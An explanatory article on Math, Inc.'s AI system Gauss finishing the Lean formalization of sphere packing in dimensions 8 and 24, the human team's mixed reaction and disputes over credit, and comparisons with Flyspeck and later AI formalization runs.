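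The measurements seem fairly reliable. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote all the software for the study at Aryal's direction, and Aryal tested it against theorems that the results had to satisfy. One test initially failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors in the software. After further corrections, every proof passed.

Aryal's method detects a repeated argument only when the copies are identical and in the same proof. It can't detect that Gauss proved several special cases of one general theorem, or that two files contain nearly the same lemma. The maintainers found those faults by reading the code.

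### What has been merged

The maintainers decided to rework Gauss's code before merging it. They planned to work with Math, Inc. and volunteers to shorten the proofs, remove duplication, generalize the results and divide the code into better modules. They wanted the work to cover both dimensions, and invited anyone interested to join the weekly packathons.

Under the rules in *Sphere Packing in Lean*, a reviewer must approve every pull request, but nobody can properly review 60,000 lines at once. Hariharan and colleagues call Gauss's pull request an "archived artifact", so the maintainers can take usable parts from it while keeping the original as a record.

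The team's paper appeared in April 2026, and its later conference version describes much the same progress. Neither version reports that the complete proof had been merged. In October, Aryal still took the code for both dimensions from Math, Inc.'s copy of the repository. The maintainers may have merged parts of it by then, but no published account lists those parts.

The definition of E2 has entered Mathlib, but people wrote that code before Gauss's run. Gauss's code has not replaced all of the team's planned work. For example, the team still planned to prove the two inequalities at the end of Viazovska's argument in a separate pull request, number 331, using Lee's algebraic method, although Gauss's complete proof must already establish the signs of the magic function and its transform. Hariharan and colleagues say that new proofs may replace Gauss's in other places too.

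In slides from April, Loeffler credited Gauss with a complete proof of the finite-dimensionality theorem for modular forms, but also listed the theorem as work in progress in his own formalization, where only the case of negative weight was finished. Although Gauss's proof had already passed Lean's checks, Loeffler was still formalizing the theorem in a form suited to further work.

Hariharan calls this remaining task "canonising" the result, and distinguished it from verifying the result in the August 2026 talk *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*. Canonising the eight-dimensional theorem would presumably mean giving each part of the proof a form that other people can adopt as standard. There would be one definition of cusp width, for real matrices, and one formula for the Fourier transform of every bell curve. A single theorem that mentions neither a nor b would cover the awkward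 contour, instead of separate proofs for a and b.

The work is slow because people have to make many of these choices before they know who will use the results. A complete proof does help, because the maintainers can change a definition and use Lean to see which later steps break. They can also replace Gauss's proofs one at a time while the main theorem stays proved.

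## Why did mathematicians react with both admiration and dismay?

Gauss's proof impressed mathematicians, but many disliked that Math, Inc. had finished a collaborative project without telling the people who ran it, most of whom were students or early in their careers. Scientific American called the community's response "muted".

The sharpest published criticism came from Jeremy Avigad's essay *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, dated 3 March 2026. Avigad supervises Hariharan's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM), which helps mathematicians adopt tools such as Lean and AI. He saw much of the episode first-hand, but was closer to Hariharan's side than to Math Inc.'s.

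### How the team found out

Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. contacted the project's maintainers in the autumn of 2025, and Math, Inc. dates the collaboration from November. After submitting some of Gauss's early proofs, the company stopped writing to the maintainers. According to the Lean community history, they assumed it had lost interest.

Meanwhile, the team kept looking for AI partners. At the ItaLean workshop in early December, Hariharan and Viazovska gave a joint talk inviting AI companies to take part and discussing how AI contributions could improve. In January the team presented its progress at the Lean Together meeting. A week later, Hariharan spoke at a workshop in Aarhus about writing proofs with language models, and the team still did not know that Math, Inc. was about to finish the proof.

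At 10 pm on 29 January 2026, Hariharan received an email from Jesse Han, who would be in Pittsburgh the next day and suggested coffee. Hariharan arranged to meet him in the morning and invited Avigad. When they met, Han asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied, "Here's the thing about dimension 8: Gauss... finished it." Avigad recalls Hariharan appearing at his office door, "looking pale", with the news, so Avigad probably missed the meeting.

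The maintainers then checked the code in a private repository, while several prominent members of the Lean community helped them decide how to respond. Once they were satisfied that the proof was genuine, they agreed to announce it jointly with Math, Inc. The announcement for dimension 8 came on 23 February, and the one for dimension 24 on 2 March.

### Silence toward a shared project

The repository was public, so Math, Inc. did not need permission to work from it. But a project with many volunteers depends on people saying what they are working on. The team had split the proof into small tasks that anyone could reserve, to keep two people from spending weeks on the same lemma. Math, Inc. set Gauss to work on all the remaining tasks without telling anyone, so people who were doing those tasks by hand in late January were unknowingly duplicating work.

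The team had been accepting AI-written pull requests, revising them to meet its standards and merging them. Avigad writes that the group hadn't expected AI collaboration to mean a company spending large amounts of computation to get a "splashy result". He calls this "drive-by proving", a phrase he borrows from the mathematician Matthew Ballard. The phrase plays on "drive-by shooting" and suggests an outsider who does something dramatic and leaves others to deal with the consequences.

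The two sides already had ties. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. was a doctoral student at EPFL, where Viazovska works, and both later acknowledged the same fund for supporting autoformalization research there. When the company presented Gauss's proof of the strong prime number theorem in September 2025, Poiroux wrote that it wanted to make the technology useful to the community and asked Lean users what interface and documentation they would like. This made the silence that followed harder to understand.

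Poiroux later told Scientific American that the small team had put the project aside to improve Gauss, then used the eight-dimensional proof to test the new version. The team was "totally surprised" when Gauss produced the whole thing. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said. He understood that the company might seem to have kept its progress secret on purpose, and promised it would be more careful in future.

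This account is believable but doesn't fully answer the complaint. Math, Inc. writes in its announcement that after the autumn results it set out to complete the rest of the project. The company could still have been surprised to finish in five days, but if finishing was the goal, someone could have told the maintainers before the run began.

The timing is somewhat in the company's favour. It had the stronger version of Gauss only by mid-January, and Han told Hariharan on 30 January, so Math, Inc. can't have kept a finished proof secret for much more than two weeks. Before that, it had only plans and some smaller results to disclose. The maintainers themselves then kept the proof private for 24 days. They did so with good reason, because a false announcement would have embarrassed everyone, but volunteers who worked on the remaining gaps in February presumably didn't know that a complete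 proof existed.

The objection was to Math, Inc.'s decision to finish the project without the sphere-packing team, not to automation as such. The team had welcomed help with individual proofs. In late 2025, shortly before these events, Collins, Frieder and colleagues surveyed mathematics students and researchers about how they wanted to use AI (*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, 2026). Of the 27 people who gave usable answers to this question, about 70 percent wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, two-thirds wanted to keep creative or strategic control, and about 15 percent never wanted to use AI. These answers fit the reaction to Gauss, although the sample was small and recruited mostly through mailing lists and social media, and one of the researchers, Cameron Freer, contributed to the sphere-packing project.

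### A student's thesis

Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. The article doesn't name the student, but it may have been Tito Sacchi, who led the work on the formula that shows the double zeros of *a*. The maintainers wrote after the announcement that Sacchi would soon begin a bachelor's thesis under Viazovska, so if he was the student, he lost some or all of his planned topic to Gauss but was still going to write a thesis.

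Even that is a real loss. A gap in a famous proof makes a good student project because it is small, clearly defined and unfilled. Once Gauss has filled it, a student can still write a shorter or more general proof, which may be more useful to the library, but it is harder to explain to an examiner why that work is new.

The team had protected Hariharan's master's project by keeping the repository private. Once the team opened the project to volunteers, anyone could work on any part, so the students' topics were safe only as long as outsiders respected the reservations.

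### Who got the credit

Avigad also worried about how Math, Inc. would present the result. Gauss had relied on almost two years of planning and creative work, mostly by early-career researchers, and Avigad thought it would be unfair to advertise the proof as a success for AI alone. Early-career researchers have the most to lose, because they still need to show future employers what they have done.

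In the event, the company shared the credit. Math, Inc. wrote that it had "helped formally verify" the theorems, named the people who wrote the blueprint and the definitions, and thanked them again at the end. Avigad acknowledges that it cooperated with the project's leaders on this. Other accounts divide the work in noticeably different ways:

| Source | What people did | What Gauss did in dimension 8 |
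|---|---|---|
| Math, Inc. | Wrote the blueprint and an extensive codebase | Proved all the remaining results |
| Hariharan and colleagues | Wrote the blueprint, the definitions and much of the theory | Carried out the final stages |
| EPFL | Wrote the blueprint and gradually translated it into Lean | Helped with "certain intermediate steps" |
| Live Science | Set out the blueprint, structure and concepts | Filled in the missing pieces |
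| Scientific American | Split the proof into tasks for volunteers | Formalized the proof |

The first two rows are the most accurate. EPFL calls Gauss's role decisive but understates what Gauss did, which was to write most of the code and complete the proof of the main theorem. Scientific American describes the human project but doesn't mention that Gauss started from that project's code, so a reader could easily conclude that Gauss did everything.

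Some readers did conclude that Gauss had worked without human help. In a Hacker News discussion of Math, Inc.'s announcement on 2 March, the first substantial comment called the proof "apparently formalized entirely autonomously". Three days later another user replied with Avigad's remarks about the human work behind it. The company had described that work fairly in the sixth paragraph of its announcement, but that does little to inform people who remember only the headline.

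### The danger of calling it finished

Avigad was more concerned that Math, Inc. would declare the project "done". Volunteers join a formalization project partly because they want to help prove a famous theorem. Once the theorem has a formal proof, the remaining work is to shorten, generalize and reorganize code that already compiles, which few people outside the field would notice. AI-written proofs need more of this work than most. Avigad reports that the project's leaders feared a "selfish credit grab" would leave nobody with a reason to do it.

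Math, Inc. wrote that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story", called organizing and maintaining formal proofs the harder challenge, and promised to keep working with the maintainers on the code. The maintainers described the announcement as the start of a new phase of the collaboration and used it to recruit helpers for their weekly packathons. Avigad thought the community was "cautiously optimistic" by then, though he added that a less kind description was that the organizers were making the best of a bad situation.

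It is hard to tell whether the fear was justified. No published account reports that the maintainers have merged the complete proof. A loss of interest would explain that, but so would the size of the job, since a few academics would need a long time to rework 60,000 lines even if they were still keen.

### What the admirers saw

Some of the strongest praise came from the people with the most reason to be upset. The maintainers called the result "nothing short of extraordinary". Hariharan and his co-authors, including Viazovska and Poiroux, describe the complete proof as a unique achievement for formal mathematics and machine learning.

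Hariharan's view is mixed. He told Scientific American that the team was "very surprised" and added, "It was our project." But he also seemed resigned: "AI is disruptive." He had been using language models to write proofs for the same project only weeks earlier, so he must have known AI was useful. He was surprised that it could finish the whole project, and so soon.

Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath who was not involved in the project, wrote an admiring commentary for Live Science. He argues that earlier tools, from the abacus to the computer, helped mathematicians calculate, while tools like Gauss help with the routine parts of reasoning. Many modern proofs already depend on more results than one person can absorb. If software can check such proofs in full, mathematicians can attempt larger ones, and Yates expects a greater need for people to ask good questions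 and invent definitions.

Yates also quotes two mathematicians on AI and formalization in general. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, thinks AI's immediate value may be in relieving people of drudgery, such as working through a thousand small cases that are simple in principle but take too long by hand. Kevin Buzzard worries that language models sound authoritative even when they are wrong, and sees formal proof as a way around this because Lean doesn't accept hidden steps. In April, Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that it felt possible for the first time to formalize "a significant fraction of mathematics" with AI.

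The argument about drudgery is a good one, but its strength depends on who would otherwise do the work. An established mathematician would gladly leave Gauss the tedious parts of the sphere-packing project, such as bounding twelve similar integrals and all their derivatives. A student might learn how the magic function works by doing them, and Hariharan had started the project to learn that. An unnamed mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine worried more generally that AI may speed up research while it "prevents us from making more mathematical researchers". Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, warned in the same article that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding mathematics.

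David Renshaw suggested a commentary on Gauss's code, like those on AlphaZero's chess games, that would let people learn from the finished proof instead. Chess players studied those games because AlphaZero played differently from people. But Gauss started from a human plan, so a commentary would be most useful where Gauss departed from that plan, and the team is still working out where it did.

Colleagues often tell Avigad that professional chess players still exist even though computers beat them easily. He finds this "small comfort", because schools don't make every child study chess and few people can make a living teaching it. Universities employ mathematicians largely to teach students of engineering, business and other subjects, whose departments may stop paying for courses in skills that AI has taken over.

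The maintainers would have had fewer grievances if Math, Inc. had told them everything from the start, but mathematicians would still have worried about AI's growing ability to prove theorems. Avigad's essay also discusses First Proof, an experiment from the same month in which mathematicians posted ten research problems they had solved but not published. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of them. Avigad concluded that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can.

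### Is the formal proof "close to worthless"?

Avigad considers the formalization alone "close to worthless". In his view, nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, so the project's value had to come from a better understanding of her results and a library that others could build on. A formal proof that is hard to read or reuse provides little of either.

In September 2026, Buzzard reached the same conclusion about a much larger formalization, a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by an internal model at Anthropic. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard had a £1 million grant to formalize a proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post, he wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He had already been 99.9 percent sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were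 completely sure. He also said that he still had work to do, because he had promised his funders additions to Mathlib and a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and Anthropic's model had formalized an older one.

Yet Buzzard was excited, because he is less sure about other parts of number theory. Some papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down properly. He is particularly uneasy about the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with other fields. A formal proof there would show exactly which assumptions each argument depends on, and a failed attempt might reveal a gap. Avigad's argument doesn't apply to such cases, since its main premise is that nobody doubts the theorem.

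The premise also gets weaker when AI can formalize many theorems instead of one. Suppose mathematicians are 99.9 percent sure of each of 1,000 published theorems, and that errors occur independently. Checking any single theorem will almost certainly confirm what they already believe, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 is wrong (1 − 0.999^1000). One of the Hacker News users made a similar point without the numbers, predicting that an attempt at formalization would eventually refute a result that nobody had doubted. Checking a thousand theorems by hand to find such errors would take far too much work, but it could be worthwhile if a machine does it.

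A theorem that everyone trusts, like Viazovska's, is the best choice for a first test of such a machine, because any failure would almost certainly be the machine's fault. If Gauss had failed on a doubtful proof, nobody could have said whether Gauss or the proof was to blame. Buzzard similarly thought the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed a great deal about what autoformalization can do. The sphere-packing run was therefore valuable, but mostly to people who wanted to know about Gauss.

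The rest depends on what the project was for. DeDeo and Duede take Avigad to mean that a formalization is worthwhile only if people revisit the mathematics while making it and, ideally, understand it better. By that standard, Gauss could not have produced much of value on its own, however tidy its code was. But the team had other aims. Hariharan also wanted to formalize a recent Fields Medal result as a milestone for the field, and Gauss's proof achieves that. For the library, it is a rough draft that contains some useful theorems. It probably did the most harm to learning by doing, because it took away the problems people had hoped to learn from. "Close to worthless" roughly describes what the formal proof added to our confidence in the theorem, but it is too harsh for the project as a whole.

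### Rules for the next project

Hariharan and colleagues blame the conflict on an "initial misalignment" between their objectives and Gauss's more direct route. They hope that working together in public will lead companies to consider what people working on such projects want when designing their systems. Poiroux signed this statement too. The group also thanks ICARM in the paper for advice on AI policy, but doesn't describe a policy.

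At least one rule would discourage a repeat. Kim Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* proposes the three-dimensional theorem as a formalization challenge on Lean's website. The entry leaves out dimension 8 under a "dedicated-external-project rule", because a separate project is already formalizing it. A company that uses the list to show off its system would therefore not be sent to a theorem others are working on. The entry is undated, so the rule may not be a response to Gauss. The rule also binds only the people who compile the list, and Math, Inc. had found the sphere-packing project without such a list.

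Avigad advises mathematicians to "own" AI instead of fighting it, by deciding how to use it and not just supplying problems for companies to test it on. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this will take time. Like Hariharan, Buzzard seems to have heard about the work only after it was finished. By his account, Anthropic's first email about it had the subject line "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem". He was at a music festival in Wales with poor reception, took the sender for a crank, and found out a week later that the proof was real. Anthropic later gave him access to a powerful computer to examine the code, and he checked that the proof was valid.

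## How does the time taken compare with earlier formalizations?

Gauss finished the eight-dimensional proof in five days. Thomas Hales and his collaborators took more than eleven years to formalize the three-dimensional theorem, so by that comparison Gauss was about 850 times as fast. The sphere-packing team expected to need only about 36 times as long as Gauss to finish the proof, though that figure is based on a rough estimate. By the autumn of 2026, other AI systems were writing formal proofs at least as quickly as Gauss had.

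### Eleven years on the Kepler conjecture

Hales and Sam Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. Their text of about 300 pages reduces the problem to one ball and its neighbours, and describes each arrangement of neighbours by a graph. One computer program then lists every graph that a counterexample could have, and another rules these out one at a time by linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. A third proves nearly a thousand more complicated inequalities that the argument relies on.

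The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that they worked on it for years, became exhausted and quit. The claims they had checked in detail were essentially correct, but there was too much computation for people to check every step. Hales, Adams and colleagues report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) that the full proof appeared only in 2006, without complete certification from the referees.

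Frustrated by the delay, Hales announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. He called the project Flyspeck, which contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team worked mostly in HOL Light, an older proof assistant than Lean, and used another, Isabelle, to verify the list of graphs. They copied the statement of that result into HOL Light by hand, a step Hales considers the weakest link in the project.

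Much of the time went into changing the mathematics. Each week, Hales asked whether revising the proof or formalizing the existing version would help more, and until shortly before the end he concluded that revising would. At one point his expanded text was nearly 600 pages long, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing up space, which made the text much shorter but required longer calculations. Serious work on formalizing the text began in 2008.

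The inequalities were the hardest part to formalize. A computer can't test a function at every point of a region, so the program used interval arithmetic, as Viazovska did for her two inequalities. Hales and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with x − arctan x, for x between 1 and 2. In that interval arctan x lies between about 0.785 and 1.107, and subtracting the ranges gives

−0.11 ≤ x − arctan x ≤ 1.22

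This doesn't show that the function is positive, although its true minimum is about 0.21. The range is too wide because it combines the smallest x with the largest arctan x, which never occur together. Cutting the interval in half solves the problem here. A Taylor approximation also works. It uses the function's value and slope at 1.5, along with a bound on how fast the slope changes, and gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927.

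Some of Flyspeck's inequalities have six variables, and halving the range of each variable produces 64 boxes to check. The team ended up with more than 23,000 inequalities. HOL Light also proves a theorem for every arithmetic operation, which is far slower than ordinary calculation. Alexey Solovyev, who developed the software for this in a doctoral thesis, sped it up by using large tables of sums and products and no more digits than each step needed. The calculation still took about 5,000 processor-hours on 32 processor cores in July and August 2014. That October, Radboud University repeated it with identical results.

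Hales puts the total effort at about 20 work-years and the code at about half a million lines. The official account has 22 authors, but 20 work-years over eleven and a half years amounts to fewer than two full-time workers.

### Later projects

A recent project shows what people can do with modern tools and very little AI. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes the formalization of a theorem about Fourier series, which express periodic functions as sums of waves. Carleson proved in 1966 that for a large class of functions the sum converges to the function at almost every point. The proof is famously difficult, and the team formalized a far-reaching generalization of the theorem. Three experts first wrote a blueprint that spelled out the routine steps for volunteers who didn't know the field. The team opened the project to volunteers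 in June 2024 and finished in July 2025.

Large teams are common in formalization. Becker and colleagues count 18 authors for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a lemma of Peter Scholze's in Lean. They also count 75 contributors, as of September 2026, to the prime number theorem project that Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao lead. In its first large test, Gauss proved the strong form of that theorem.

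| Project | Time | People | Lines of code | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck | January 2003 to August 2014 | 22 authors | about 500,000 | A new proof still under review |
| Carleson's theorem | June 2024 to July 2025 | 14 main authors, 14 smaller contributors | 35,600 | A detailed blueprint |
| Strong prime number theorem, by Gauss | Three weeks, announced September 2025 | Math, Inc. staff, who corrected the blueprint | about 25,000 | A human blueprint and some code from the human project |
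| Sphere packing in dimension 8, by people | March 2024 to January 2026, unfinished | 6 main authors and volunteers | about 20,000 | Viazovska's paper |
| Sphere packing in dimension 8, by Gauss | Five days in January 2026 | No mathematical help during the run | 60,000 more, before compression | The team's blueprint and code |
| Sphere packing in dimension 24, by Gauss | Two weeks, probably in February 2026 | No mathematical help, according to Math, Inc. | about 130,000 more | The 2016 paper and the existing code |

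### Why years against days is misleading

Flyspeck and the Gauss runs were very different tasks. The eight-dimensional proof reduces to two inequalities in one variable, and Lee's algebraic method proves them without any large calculation. Flyspeck needed nearly a thousand inequalities in up to six variables, a verified list of graphs and a large collection of linear programs.

Hales's team was also checking a proof that referees had not approved in the usual way. They corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in what they call the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. By 2026, experts had studied Viazovska's proof for almost ten years, and Gauss found only a misprint in it.

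The five days do not include the time spent preparing the blueprint, the definitions and the first 20,000 lines of code. The sphere-packing project was 23 months old when the team learned of the finished proof, while Flyspeck took 139 months from its announcement to its last calculation. By this measure, the eight-dimensional proof took about a sixth as long as Flyspeck.

Later projects also start with better libraries. HOL Light's library of geometry and measure theory grew largely because Flyspeck needed it. When the sphere-packing project began, Hariharan and colleagues could already find many of the definitions and properties of Eisenstein series and theta functions in Mathlib. By March 2026, Mathlib had about 2.2 million lines (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026), more than four times as many as all of Flyspeck.

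Calendar time is a poor measure of how much effort volunteers put in. The members of the sphere-packing team had other work to do, while Gauss could run continuously on the formalization alone.

Lines of code are a poor way to correct for this. Math, Inc. points out that the largest single-purpose human projects rarely exceed 500,000 lines, and argues that three weeks with Gauss, the combined length of the two sphere-packing runs, are now enough for a project of a size that used to take people years. But line counts depend heavily on how much anyone tidies the code first, and Aryal found that even after Gauss's clean-up, the proofs contained far more avoidable repetition than human ones do. The Carleson figure also excludes blank lines and comments, and half a million lines of HOL Light do not contain the same amount of mathematics as half a million lines of Lean.

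Some of the faults in AI-written code also appear when people write code in a hurry to prove one theorem. The Flyspeck team stated most lemmas only as generally as they needed, and at one stage had three slightly different libraries for lists. Hales wrote years after the project ended that its code still needed organizing before others could easily use it.

Lua Viana Reis made a similar point in a discussion among Lean users on 8 January 2026, a few weeks before Gauss finished dimension 8. Reis argued that a well-designed library is useful for much more than checking statements, and that automatically formalizing an introductory book is a long way from building such a library. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. agreed, writing that otherwise "already in February, we could get a 2 million lines 'library'".

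### Five days against six months

The fairest available comparison is from the same starting point, the team's blueprint and code. Gauss finished from there in five days, while the team estimated that it would have taken them another six months with existing tools. By that estimate, Gauss was about 36 times as fast.

The six-month estimate may be too low. The team averaged about 870 lines a month over its first 23 months. At that rate, it would have added about 5,000 lines in six more months, while Gauss added about 40,000 even after the first compression. At the Carleson team's rate of about 2,700 lines a month, the total would have been about 16,000. People would have needed fewer lines than Gauss, but it seems unlikely that they would have needed only one-eighth as many, so the team would probably have had to write faster to finish in six months.

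The pace was rising because the maintainers had begun to use language models themselves. The "existing tools" therefore already included AI, and they improved a great deal over the next six months. With the improved tools, the team might have finished sooner than it expected.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the five-day figure doesn't show how much work Gauss did. If the six main authors had each spent ten hours a week on the project for 26 weeks, they would have worked 1,560 hours in total. One copy of Gauss running nonstop for five days works for 120 hours, so 13 copies would match that total. Without knowing the number of copies or the bill, nobody outside Math, Inc. can say whether the proof took less work or cost less.

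The two sides were also aiming for different results. The team's six months would have produced code that the maintainers had reviewed as it came in, whereas Gauss's code still needed rewriting before they could merge it. Under any reasonable estimate of the work that remained, Gauss saved a lot of time in producing a proof that Lean accepts, but it isn't clear that it saved any in producing one that others could maintain and reuse.

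### How soon others matched Gauss

In *The Shape of Math To Come* (September 2025), Kontorovich explains why the speed of formalization matters. The paper assumes that new mathematics grows exponentially at a rate δ and that formal libraries grow at a rate ε. If δ is larger than ε, the libraries cover a shrinking share of mathematics. Kontorovich thought this was the case in 2025 and that only automation could change it. Gloeckle and colleagues are more pessimistic about human effort alone, because Mathlib has grown roughly linearly in recent years, and a library that grows linearly falls behind exponential growth even faster.

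Qi and Weber (2026), in *Choir*, list Josef Urban's January 2026 paper "130k lines of formal topology in two weeks" among the year's large formalizations. Urban used a single ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, to formalize material from the opening chapters of a well-known topology textbook. He produced about as many lines per day as Gauss did in the same month.

At the end of March, Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported that their system had formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in one week. The book has more than 500 pages, and the Lean version has 130,000 lines. The system copies the way human teams work:

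- "Sketcher" agents turn a chapter into definitions and theorem statements, with a sorry in place of each proof.
- "Prover" agents fill in the proofs, or report that a statement is wrong or needs a lemma.
- "Reviewer" agents check each pull request, some for whether the statements match the book and others for the quality of the code.
- A queue tests each approved change before merging it, so that the shared code always compiles.

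The run used about 30,000 agents, all copies of Claude 4.5 Opus, a general-purpose model that anyone could pay to use. It cost about $100,000, which the researchers consider no more than a human team's salaries for the same work. Qi and Weber say it would have cost $430,000 without prompt caching, a discount for text that the model has already processed. At the same price per line, Gauss's 60,000 new lines in dimension 8 would have cost about $46,000 with caching or $200,000 without it. The actual cost could be well outside that range, because a research proof may need more failed attempts per line.

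The textbook was an easier target in some ways. The researchers chose it because it has complete proofs, depends on few outside results and needs little that Mathlib lacks. But they also showed that the method could be repeated. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May they had used a successor system on 26 textbooks and produced 500,000 lines, about as many as Flyspeck.

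The run that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem started on 7 August 2026 and took about eleven days, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 theorems, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher, such as which theorem to finish soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the computation at about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. It also reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map of all the theorem statements and showed which ones the agents could attempt next.

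About 7 percent of the substantial lines in the final proof came from those failed attempts, and it is unclear whether the eleven days include the time spent on those attempts. Math, Inc. has not said whether Gauss made any unsuccessful attempts at the sphere-packing proof before the five-day run.

| Run in 2026 | Time | Lines written | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, topology | Two weeks | 130,000 | 9,300 |
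| Gauss, dimension 8 | Five days | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| Gauss, dimension 24 | Two weeks | 130,000, after clean-up | 9,300 |
| Meta, algebraic combinatorics | One week | 130,000 | 18,600 |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | Eleven days | 13 million | 1.2 million |

The last row doesn't mean that Claude did a hundred times as much mathematics per day as Gauss. Claude's proof has about 430 lines for each theorem, some of them boilerplate, while the combinatorics code has about 22 for each definition or theorem. Even so, Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger task than either sphere-packing proof, and mathematicians had expected formalizing it to take years.

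A smaller experiment by Anthropic is better evidence that such speeds had become ordinary. Researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions for three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A year earlier, Gauss had needed three weeks and regular help from mathematicians to formalize another classical theorem about primes. Qi and Weber built Choir so that volunteers could pool subscriptions like these on one project. They expect that academic groups and even hobbyists will soon be able to complete large formalizations.

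By October, some new theorems came with Lean proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of results on open problems, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results, about 156 of which (42 percent) had a complete Lean proof. They estimated that the computing for an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, though it is unclear whether that includes the Lean code. Four days after the release, they warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

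Aryal counted 524 projects in OpenAI's library two weeks later. A random sample of 96 contained about 36,000 theorems, so the whole library probably has close to 200,000, compared with about 267,000 in Mathlib.

Gauss's pace was therefore not exceptional for long, and in lines per day it was hardly exceptional even in January 2026. Its target was more unusual. Urban's agent and Meta's system formalized textbooks, which explain their subjects step by step. Gauss completed the formalization of a recent research proof that experts had been working on for almost two years, including the step with contours that had held them up. Among the projects compared here, the next clearly harder one was Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in August, less than seven months later.

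## Could proof assistants become mathematics' common language?

Lean is close to being mathematicians' common standard for judging whether a proof is correct. AI systems also use it to pass results to one another, though mostly within single projects. There is much less evidence that people will come to think or teach in it.

### Using a theorem without rereading its proof

Math, Inc. predicts that formalization will make known results "searchable, composable, and machine-navigable". The company's Jesse Han has compared the change to programmers leaving punched cards behind. A programmer who handed in a stack of cards had to wait to learn whether the program worked, and a mathematician who submits a paper may wait years for referees. Lean can detect an error in seconds. But the comparison probably understates how much mathematicians would have to change, because programmers could give up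 punched cards without learning a new language.

The most important word in the company's prediction is "composable". Kontorovich writes that mathematicians feel responsible for understanding the proof of every theorem they cite. In graduate school he could quote one deep result, Pierre Deligne's proof of the Weil conjectures, but had to know everything else from the ground up. A formal statement spells out every assumption, so he hopes mathematicians will one day use each other's theorems as engineers use standard parts.

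The eight-dimensional theorem shows how this would work. Suppose someone needs to know that a particular packing S is no denser than E8:

```lean
example (S : SpherePacking 8) : S.density ≤ E8Packing.density := by
  rw [← SpherePacking.MainTheorem]         -- E8's density is the constant
  exact le_iSup SpherePacking.density S    -- S cannot exceed the constant
```

The first step replaces the density of E8 with the sphere packing constant. The second uses the fact that no packing's density can exceed the least upper bound of all packing densities. Whoever writes these lines doesn't need to know what a modular form is. The lines will still work if the team replaces the entire proof of the main theorem, as long as the theorem's statement stays the same.

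They work because both pieces of code use the same definition of a packing. Sharing a library matters more than sharing a programming language, because if another project had defined packings differently, someone would first have to prove that the two definitions agree.

Other projects could use several parts of the sphere-packing code. The definitions of packings and density cover every dimension, as does the Cohn-Elkies bound, so a formal proof for dimension 4 could begin with `SpherePackingConstant 4`. The theory of modular forms and the tactic `norm_numI` are useful well beyond packings.

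People designed nearly all of this, and their work has lasted longer than Gauss's. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the team kept working on a good formalization of dimension 8 and soon decided that tidying Gauss's code would take more effort than it saved. The team then discarded the code and redid the work, still with a lot of help from AI.

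They conclude that Math, Inc.'s effort demonstrated the technology but otherwise "contributed nothing to mathematics". That is too sweeping because it leaves out dimension 24, where the team has not announced a replacement and Gauss probably reused its own earlier proofs. But the fate of the eight-dimensional code strongly supports their main point, that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Gauss made the theorem more certain but gave other mathematicians few new definitions or lemmas to work with.

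### Fields that Lean can't yet describe

In September 2025 Kontorovich could not state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean, because its library, Mathlib, lacked the definitions. A year later this was still a problem in many fields. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to express the conjecture, before any attempt to prove it.

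Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones, which define the exceptional "sporadic" groups.

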